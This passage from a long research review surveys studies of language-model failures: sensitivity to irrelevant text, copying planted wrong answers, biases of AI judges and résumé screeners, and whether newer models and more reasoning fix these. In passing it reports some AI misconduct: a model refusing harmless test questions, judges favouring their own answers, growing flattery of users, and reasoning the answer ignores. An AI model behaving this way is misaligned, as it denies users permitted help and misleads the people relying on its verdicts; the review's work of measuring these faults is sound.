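| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 8.5 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 21.5 | 10.6 | 34.4 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA questions fell by 12.2 points. For Mistral Large 3, the corresponding drop was 53.2 points. The small drops on Humanity's Last Exam are less reassuring because the models answered only 4% to 13% of those questions correctly to begin with, so their accuracy couldn't fall much.

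The worst tenth of any noisy set of results will include some questions on which the model scored badly by chance. The researchers therefore estimated how large each measure would be if the meaningless text had no effect, and subtracted that amount. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this lowered the estimate of worst-tail degradation from 20.6 points to 10.0. As a check, they used half of the answers to pick the worst questions and measured the fall on the other half, which gave 12.0 points.

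The affected questions barely overlapped between models. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model were on average uncorrelated with those in another, although each model's changes were fairly consistent between two halves of its answers. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected. Results tended to change somewhat more on questions where a model was already unsure, but in either direction. A developer therefore cannot find the affected questions by reading them or by testing a different model.

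GPT-5.4 got a simple sum wrong when meaningless, invented words were added to the prompt. The model had to compute 22/2 + 9 and choose from ten options. Without the added words, it first wrote "A. 19", then worked out that the sum was 20 and corrected its choice. With them, it also began with 19, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. In other cases the added words helped. When asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical line of symmetry, the model chose Z, which is not a vowel, but it correctly chose E when the invented words came first.

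More natural kinds of irrelevant text, such as random web pages and earlier questions with their answers, had similar effects, and even ten tokens of invented words caused some instability. Reasoning only partly helped. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA, where most errors are wrong facts. Low reasoning effort sharply reduced both measures in GPT-5.4, but going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. At high effort, the calculation errors largely disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

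The same model tends to fail on the same questions, so these failures are not ordinary randomness, and asking again with the same irrelevant text will often not help. It is unclear whether they reflect a spurious bias in the strict sense, because the invented words do not point to any answer and nobody has identified a shortcut behind the failures.

### Wrong answers already in the prompt

Models often copy a wrong answer that already appears in the prompt. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested wrong answers suggested by the user and wrong answers planted in earlier turns of the conversation as the model's own replies. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, the user's wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 39%, and the planted replies lowered it by 37%. The models' tendency to agree with the user therefore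 cannot be the whole explanation.

Repetition made the problem worse. In three small open models, one planted mistake lowered performance by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. The models became more likely to repeat a wrong answer when the same question was asked again, whereas a person would probably suspect that the earlier answers had been wrong. In a test of seven small models on GPQA, 65% to 94% of the wrong answers after five planted mistakes were copies of the planted one. Each question had three wrong options, so chance alone would give about 33%. The researchers picked the planted answer at random, so it was not a mistake the models were especially likely to make on their own. Models also failed on questions they had reliably solved before, so the ability to answer a question gave little protection.

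Even a correct example in a prompt can make a model's answers less varied. Nam and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five programming problems. For each one, they showed it a working solution, repeated over five earlier turns, and then asked for 50 more attempts. On three of the problems, it wrote exactly the same program all 50 times. This is harmless when the user needs only one good program, but not when they want alternatives.

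Reinforcement learning can make models less likely to copy mistakes in a prompt. The training prompts contain planted wrong answers, and the model is rewarded for answering correctly anyway. After this training, Gemma-2-2B averaged 46% on logical reasoning tests with three planted mistakes in the prompt, compared with 29% after the same training without planted answers. Qwen3-4B improved on questions about social situations but not on logical reasoning. The training also did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts. Starting a new conversation is simpler for users, and it removes the earlier wrong answers from the prompt.

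## What goes wrong when models grade work or screen people?

Developers often use a language model to grade other models' answers, and some employers use one to screen job applicants. These tasks usually have no answer key, so a biased verdict is hard to spot. Researchers look for bias by changing a detail that should not matter, such as the order of two answers or the name on a résumé, and checking whether the verdict changes.

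### Longer answers

Researchers call a model that grades text a judge. It typically compares two answers to a question and picks the better one. Longer answers often contain more information, so a judge that always picks the longer one will often be right. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, learn this shortcut and give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text does not help.

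*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that gets 80% of the first kind right and 50% of the second has a bias of 30 points. If the longer answer is better in four-fifths of the test pairs, that judge still scores 74% overall, so the bias is easy to miss. The paper found that the mix of test pairs also hid a bias toward more informative answers in models that judge answers about images. These judges scored above 65% when that preference was misleading in 32% of pairs, but barely beat guessing when it was misleading in half.

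Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four open models summarise 200 recent science articles from the *Guardian*. Four judges then compared the summaries: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini on minimal reasoning, GPT-OSS-120b on medium reasoning and DeepSeek-V3.1. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. After the researchers made the models revise each summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer summary won only 57%. Some of the longer summaries in the first comparison may have deserved to win, since 14 extra words can hold another fact. No people rated the summaries, so the study can't rule this out.

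*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from quality more directly. In 50 pairs of answers, one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. A second set paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple markup for headings and bullet points. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference.

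| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Each of the five judges chose a complete answer over the same answer cut to 40% of its length in at least 88% of comparisons. They can therefore detect missing content, but three of them also reward filler.

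Developers can equalise the lengths of the answers before judging, as Zarei and colleagues did, or correct the results afterwards by calculating a length-controlled win rate. To do this, they fit a statistical model of the judge's preferences that includes the difference in length, then remove the length term and recalculate how often each system would win. Either method can overcorrect, denying credit to an answer that is longer for a good reason.

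### Which answer comes first

Swapping two answers cannot change which is better, so a judge whose verdict changes with the order has position bias. Zarei and colleagues ran this test on the summaries of equal length and required the judges to pick a winner. The winner changed in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders in 52% of pairs, and the second in both orders in 1%. When the article came after the summaries, these figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

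Soumik found almost no position bias (at most 0.04), but that test used identical answers and allowed ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found most position bias in pairs of answers that differ but are about equally good. Allowing ties does not always help. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers containing advertisements and could declare a tie, but swapping the order of the answers still produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average.

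The size of the bias also varies greatly between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 comparisons in which the order of the texts affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. In 794 of them, the model chose whichever text came second both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such order-affected comparisons on the same material, and its preference for the second text was much weaker.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the model twice, swapping the answers the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. In Soumik's tests on ordinary chatbot answers, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human raters from 63.5% to 68.2%. But it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on pairs where one answer was clearly better and the other had superficial appeal. Part of that drop occurred because the scoring counted every tie on these pairs as an error. A team could avoid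 those errors by sending ties to a human reviewer.

Zarei and colleagues got more consistent verdicts by having the judge analyse the summaries on four criteria before comparing them, and by letting it answer "equal". Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without either change. Offering "equal" without the analysis sometimes increased disagreement, because judges used it in one order and not the other. Even with both changes, judges picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, because they mostly answered "equal". It is also unknown whether people would agree with the more consistent verdicts.

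### The judge's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It is hard to measure because a model that answered a question wrongly may also be unable to recognise the right answer. It might then vote for its own answer out of confusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and measured the probability, s, that the judge voted for the worse answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured s again:

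self-preference = s(own inferior answer) − s(another model's inferior answer).

On one set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior answers with a probability of 39.1%, but subtracting the control reduced this to 6.8 percentage points. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. Some judges still clearly favored their own answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the remaining effect was 23.3 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Most of these models date from 2024, so newer judges may behave differently.

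*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of answers also influences a judge's preference for its own. A judge that tends to write in markdown and also prefers markdown will favour its own work, even if it does not recognise the work as its own. People prefer markdown less strongly. On 30 of Soumik's pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

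Labels identifying who produced the work can also bias LLM judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges rate selections rather than written text, so style could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know whose selection they were rating. But they raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. Developers should therefore remove authors' names as well as formatting before asking a model to judge the work.

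Using a judge from another model family prevents a model from grading itself, but it does not remove biases that the families share. In Soumik's test, judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all preferred markdown. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. A panel of judges from different companies can agree on a verdict because they share a bias.

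### Names on a résumé

Screening audits use matched applications that differ only in a cue to the applicant's race or gender, such as a name. A model can learn from its training text to associate certain names with certain occupations or levels of success, even though a name is no evidence of whether someone can do a job.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job postings. Each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White, and the model decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for race or gender. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points,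 and GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training caused the reversal, but they did not test this, and only one of their models predates 2024.

The average gap understates how often a name changes a decision. GPT-3.5-turbo made different decisions within 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. These partly cancel out, leaving an average gap of 2.12 points. Llama 3.1 8B made different decisions within 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total and five times its average gap.

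A more recent audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found no reliable racial or gender effect in hiring, lending or medical triage. It tested Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning turned off where possible. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one. In hiring, the data rule out a ranking penalty larger than about 0.05 places, but the audit could have missed penalties of 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage.

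A model's bias can depend on whether it compares candidates or assesses them separately. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models choosing between equally qualified men and women more often picked the résumé with a woman's name. When the models assessed each résumé separately, their assessments of men and women were close to equal. An employer who tests a model on one résumé at a time can therefore miss a bias that appears when the employer uses it to compare candidates.

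### Other cues to the same group

Deleting the name from a résumé leaves other cues in place. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them older and including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and a few descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. All five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by an average of 0.98% to 2.82%.

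To find out which cues mattered, the researchers swapped the descriptions between male and female versions of 300 résumés. They tested four models, each in two recruiter roles. When the name, title and pronouns stayed the same, the male-coded descriptions raised the pay estimate in all eight cases, by 1.03% to 2.85%. A male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in four of the eight when the descriptions stayed the same. Removing the names would therefore have left much of the gap. But some of the descriptions may be relevant to pay, since a technical lead and a people manager can do different jobs.

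Dialect is another such cue. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models suggested less prestigious jobs when given text in African American English. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues to the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped. Showing that a model treats Black and White names alike therefore cannot rule out bias based on dialect.

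Models can often infer an applicant's background from an anonymised résumé. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés for jobs in Singapore that listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies but no names. The models scored 0.925 to 0.997 out of 1 at identifying ethnicity, and nearly as high at identifying gender. When choosing whom to hire, they favoured résumés with cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although the job-related content was identical.

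Languages were the main clue to ethnicity in that study, but removing them may not be enough to hide it. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open models 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing only English. The models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. This hardly affected their hiring scores, however, and any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100.

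Chen and Xiao also produced a large disparity just by forbidding ties. When models had to choose between equivalent résumés, they appeared to select minority applicants at 0.39 times the rate for Anglo applicants. The disparity vanished when ties were allowed. Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so a forced choice does not explain their result. But one of their measures counts only résumés that share the top score for a job, so an applicant can be excluded for scoring one point lower out of 100. That matters if an employer shortlists only the top scorers.

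### Averages that hide harm

An employer needs results for each combination of race and gender, for the same reason that developers check worst-group accuracy. Suppose a model advances 52% of White men, 52% of White women, 48% of Black men and 56% of Black women, with equally many applicants in each group. Black and White applicants both advance 52% of the time, so comparing results by race alone would miss the lower rate for Black men. Keita and colleagues cite a similar case from a 2025 study by An and colleagues, in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men.

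Telling a model to be fair does not reliably remove its bias. Keita and colleagues told five models to act as a senior recruiter with fairness training and standardised methods, but all five still estimated higher salaries for men. They also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions failed once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Despite the instructions, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points.

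Asking a model for an explanation has mixed effects. Tan and colleagues found that it widened the disparities in some models, while *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced bias on word-association tests by up to 91% in some settings. Employers have more control over what the model sees, and can remove names and any languages or hobbies the job does not require, and randomise the order of candidates. They need to repeat the audit on the edited applications, because the remaining text may still reveal an applicant's background.

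## Do newer models and longer reasoning remove these biases?

Newer models have stopped making many of the mistakes that researchers reported in 2023 and 2024, but some biases remain and a few have grown. Longer reasoning mostly helps with calculation and following rules. It helps much less when a model has misread a picture, and it can't help when the final answer doesn't depend on the reasoning.

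### Fifty findings, tested again

The strongest evidence that these faults are fading comes from Queen and Zou, who revisited 50 widely cited findings about language models. They repeated each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date. They then compared the line's value for 30 September 2026 with the original result:

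relative effect size = effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper.

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as the paper reported, and 0 means it has disappeared. Queen and Zou count a finding as expired when the value is 0.2 or less. For example, Walters and Wilder reported in 2023 that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. If the effect is the share of fake references, this finding expires once the share falls to 11%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 now rarely invent references, although some other models still do.

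| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other number bases, inventing references, abandoning a correct answer when the user challenges it |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Failing at questions that require combining two facts, some social biases, judges' preference for longer answers |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
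| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges' preference for their own answers, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven choice of "random" numbers |

Five of the nine findings about reasoning no longer held. Even among the ten findings about models as judges and raters, only three persisted or grew stronger.

One of those three is self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues traced most of the apparent self-preference in slightly older judges to confusion about which answer was right. That doesn't explain the recent growth well, because newer judges should be confused less often. Newer judges may instead be writing the better answer more often, in which case an experiment that doesn't control for quality would mistake some correct verdicts for bias.

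A bias classed as expired can have reversed instead of disappearing. Queen and Zou class the old preference for AI-written abstracts as expired, but their trend line shows that it has reversed. Gao and colleagues found a similar reversal in hiring, where several later models favoured the names that GPT-3.5-turbo had disadvantaged.

The trend also describes models in general, so a bias can fade in most models but remain strong in the one a company uses. The choice of findings probably also makes progress look faster than it is. Developers had good reason to fix the letter-counting mistakes that people mocked online, but nobody outside a company knows about a stray HTML tag in its complaints data.

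According to *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, the effects that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within six weeks of the paper that described the problem, but a stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. The average excludes effects that still exist, so it understates how long a typical effect lasts. About 60% of the effects were still noticeable two years after publication.

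Many studies test models that are already old by the time the results are published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the work appeared online. In a commentary on Queen and Zou's study, Stephen Turner (2026) gives the example of a paper from April 2026 that reported doctoral students outperforming generative AI on some exam questions but had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

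A replacement model may still have its predecessor's bias. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether to invest in startups, and how much, when the founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The audit was run three times over 13 months. The successors of retired models showed the same bias as their predecessors, but its size and form were significantly different. Even a model that kept its name had a significantly different pattern of bias a year later. An investor could not have predicted how the current model would treat a particular founder from either the old result or the trend across the industry.

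### A model's best and its dependable performance

Asking a model each question once cannot show whether it is always right or only usually right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in a family require the same skill but may differ in names, layout or order of clauses. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without search or other tools.

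If a model answers a question correctly in c of its six tries, the probability that four tries picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying this probability across the four questions gives the model's dependable score for the family. Suppose a model makes a single mistake in its 24 tries at one family. Its ordinary accuracy is 23/24, or 95.8%. On the question with the mistake, the probability of four correct tries is only 5/15, so its dependable score for the family is 33%.

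| Model (highest reasoning setting tested) | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right in all four tries | Dependable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
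| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but their dependable scores averaged 86%. Newer versions had higher dependable scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's was 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, and Claude Fable 5.2's was 24 points higher than Fable 5.1's.

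Dependable scores are lower than single-try scores partly because a small error rate adds up over 16 tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly across the questions, its dependable score would have been about 70% (0.978 to the power of 16). It scored 92.4% because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. Asking this model again would correct very few of its errors. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

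Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the models gave at least one correct answer in nearly every family. This is weak evidence, because with 16 tries per family, a model that guessed right only 20% of the time would also get at least one right in 97% of families. The results for single questions are more informative. The five best models failed all four tries on 1.6% to 3.0% of questions.

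The test also doesn't show that people are more dependable. People correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family, slightly below the single-try scores of the twelve best models. Nobody asked them to answer sixteen times, but if their mistakes were random, their dependable score would be about 21%.

Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the models' wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow. These mistakes were not obviously spurious biases. It attributed another 8% to answering the well-known version of a changed puzzle or accepting a false premise, so the fault that altered riddles exposed persists.

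These percentages can't serve as error rates for everyday use, because a question could enter the test only if at least one model in a trial group got it wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so they played no part in that step. But answers from tested models did influence the later quality checks and the choice of which question to drop from each family. Different models often failed on the same question in a family. In one family, 15 of the 18 models got the same spatial question wrong, but few missed the other three. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of meaningless text, by contrast, each model failed on different questions.

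### Do larger models rely less on shortcuts?

Larger models are often better at learning the real task, as they were when comparing countries by area. But in the experiments by Shaib and colleagues, the link between grammar and subject matter was no weaker in larger models.

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so researchers compare product tiers instead. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the small GPT-6 Luna was far less dependable than GPT-6 Astra, but higher-tier models did not always score better. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon beat the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon by 5 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat Opus 5.5 by almost as much, partly because Opus refused some harmless questions.

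In 2022, McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. They chose eleven winning tasks. In one, the model had to write a famous saying with a different last word. Larger models had memorized the saying better, so they were more likely to give its usual ending.

Later that year, Wei and colleagues at Google tried the same eleven tasks on models trained with about five times as much computing power. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, but on six others it fell and then recovered in a U-shaped curve. They suggested that a small model can do neither the real task nor a distracting wrong one, a medium-sized model learns the wrong one, and a large model learns to ignore it. Chan and colleagues later saw a similar sequence during a single model's training, in which the model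 followed shortcuts before it learned to compare values. Inverse scaling was therefore temporary for many tasks, though the contest gave no way to predict when performance would recover as models grew.

### What does longer reasoning change?

In many current models, developers can set how much the model reasons before answering. Kelly and colleagues tested the effect of this by running the same models on the same questions at different settings, and most models became more dependable at the higher setting. Reasoning length is measured in tokens, which companies count differently, so the token figures can be compared only between models from the same company.

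| Model | Average reasoning tokens, low → highest setting | Dependable score, low → highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 74.3% → 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 63.1% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 35.3% → 67.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65 → 382 | 80.9% → 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 252 → 5,162 | 61.1% → 63.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 86.8% → 85.8% |
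| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 861 → 8,150 | 39.6% → 56.8% |

The models that gained most had usually done very little reasoning at the low setting. Gemini 4 Neon already used 787 tokens at that setting, and using twelve times as many made no real difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash is an exception, since it used a similar number of tokens at the low setting but still improved by 17 points. The earlier Gemini 3.6 Flash could also run without reasoning. Its dependable score was 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at the low setting and 44.7% at the high one, so the low setting brought most of the gain.

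The benefit also depended on the task. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's dependable score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about what is in an image. A model can check its arithmetic by working through it again, but if it has miscounted the mugs in an image, it will reason from the wrong number.

The tests of similar scientists gave mixed results as well, since higher effort helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 a great deal but GPT-5.2 very little.

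### When the pattern outweighs the picture

In *Pattern over Pixels*, Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026) tested whether models notice small differences between similar elements on a web page. Similar boxes in a row or stack nearly always have the same width. They took 30 real pages and made one box 10% or 20% wider or narrower than its neighbours. They did the same with the font size of one item in a menu or other repeated text. Each model saw a screenshot and the page's code with the changed value blanked out, and had to fill in the value. An answer of 100% counted as biased because it copied the neighbours.

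The test was run on five models in March 2026. On average, they gave the biased answer for 70% of the boxes and 80% of the text items. The most accurate model, Codex-5.3, got 69% of the boxes right but only 14% of the text items. The models gave biased answers more often when the differences were small, and they did so 82% of the time when boxes were 10% too wide.

ChatGPT-5.3 set its own reasoning length. It used no reasoning tokens in 806 of its 1,440 answers, and 93.2% of these were biased. The share was 40.8% when it used around 64 tokens and 39.7% when it used around 149, so the answers with the longest reasoning were biased only slightly less often than those with around 64 tokens.

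The researchers point out that this is a correlation. The model may have reasoned for longer because it had already noticed that one box looked odd, in which case the reasoning did not cause the better answer. *Humanity's First Exam* controlled the reasoning effort and found small gains on images, which is another reason for caution, although it used different models and tasks.

Answers were often wrong even when the bias was weaker. With around 64 reasoning tokens, ChatGPT-5.3 was correct only 21.3% of the time, which leaves about 38% of answers that were neither correct nor copied from the neighbours. In those cases, the model departed from the pattern but could not measure the difference.

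Some models measured a box's width correctly and then dismissed the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 calculated that one box was about 118% of the normal width, rounded this to 120%, and then answered 100% because that matched the other boxes. Claude Opus 4.6 described another box as about 80% of the full width and also answered 100% for the same reason. More reasoning can't correct this kind of error if the model keeps favoring the pattern over its own measurement.

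The wording of the task may have encouraged that choice. The prompt asked for the value that would recreate, for example, "the four stacked information cards", and did not mention that one of them might differ. A web designer given the same request might also assume that the odd width was a mistake. A prompt that told the model to reproduce every deviation could well lower the bias rates, but the researchers did not test one.

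### When the answer does not follow the reasoning

A model can also write out its reasoning and then ignore it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, produced this behaviour in very small models trained from scratch on arithmetic. The numbers wrapped round after 96, as hours do after 12 on a clock. A typical example is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96,

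where the middle part is the written reasoning and −1 wraps round to 96. The researchers put random errors into some of the training examples, both in the original problem and in the middle step.

To test whether a trained model used its middle step, the researchers replaced the first number in it. If the step became 30 − 19, a model that relied on it would answer 11, while one that worked directly from the problem would still answer 96. With few errors in the training data, the models followed their written steps. Once errors in the middle step passed a certain level, the models increasingly skipped it. That level depended on how many errors the problems contained. At moderate error levels, the models first learned to use the step and later learned to ignore it.

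Skipping the step made sense given that training data, because the original problem predicted the answer more reliably than the step did. The experiment shows that a model can be trained on worked solutions without learning to use them. Where a model ignores its own steps, making them longer or more accurate will not improve the answer. The experiment does not show that a misleading cue makes a model skip steps, because the errors in the training data were random and did not point to any particular answer. It also does not show how often large commercial models skip steps.

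Cues can also influence which method a model chooses before it starts to reason. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* that this happens when training solutions show a choice without the reason for it. In one experiment, small models had to find a route through a branching diagram. The training examples showed only the successful route, and nothing at the first fork indicated which branch to take. After long training, the models were highly confident in their choice of branch even when it was wrong. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could change the choice, so the models were responding to details irrelevant to the route.

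The researchers found a similar effect with school mathematics problems, which a model could solve either in words or by writing a short program. Half of the training solutions used each method. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, the model increasingly favored one method on each new problem, although the training data gave no reason for the choice. Its accuracy on a single try kept improving, but the chance that at least one of many tries would succeed rose at first and then fell sharply, because the model kept using the same method.

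This makes a common safeguard, asking a model several times, less useful. Repeated attempts help only if they can fail in different ways, and a model that picks its method based on an irrelevant detail will tend to pick the same one each time. Training on both kinds of solution for every problem largely prevented the loss. Making a trained model begin its attempts with different words also recovered some of the lost solutions, which suggests that the model could still apply the other method but had stopped using it.

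## Do high exam scores show that a model is fit for medical work?

Language models now beat human experts on some medical exams. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026, and the two best scored 94.7% on questions from the American medical licensing exam, compared with 87% for human experts. Such scores show that a model can usually pick the right answer from a short list. In medical work, a model may also have to answer without a list, notice that every suggested answer is wrong, apply the current rules, or report accurately what a patient's notes contain. Models do much worse on some of these tasks, although part of the gap comes from how researchers built the tests.

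### What the options give away

When each question has four options, a test-taker who knows nothing gets 25% right on average by guessing. The options also show how specific the answer should be, and they can remind a test-taker of the answer or help them eliminate implausible choices. Both people and models benefit from this.

Models can sometimes infer an exam question from its answer options alone. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. In 26.8% of cases, Qwen 3.7 Plus wrote a question that tested the same point as the original, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 9.3%. The researchers found little sign that memorisation explained this. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 of the successful reconstructions and judged that a reader could infer 107 of them from the options and standard textbook associations. None reproduced a distinctive detail of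 the original question.

In *PersianMedQA*, Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues (2025) ran a partial-input test on Iranian medical exams, hiding the question and showing only the answer options. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview chose correctly 35.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. It did best on medical ethics, at 46.8%, where the right options often contained phrases such as "informed consent" and options such as withholding information from the patient were easy to reject. A model can therefore do fairly well on ethics questions by choosing whatever sounds most ethical, without considering the case.

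These cues probably add little to a high score, because they help only on questions the model can't otherwise answer. The same model scored 82.4% on the complete Persian questions. If it could answer 73% of them without the cues and relied on the options alone for the rest, it would score about 82%, and the cues would account for only 3 points of that. The cues may help more when a model can compare the options with the question, which this test could not measure.

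### Answering without the options

To see how much the options help in total, Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them from 2,576 questions and asked twelve of the models to answer in their own words. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, a drop of 31.3 points before rounding. The last column of the table compares the tokens each model used per question without and with the options. The comparison is approximate because the counts include the prompt and the two conditions covered slightly different sets of questions.

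| Model | With options | Without options | Fall (points) | Tokens used without options, as a share of tokens with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 30% |
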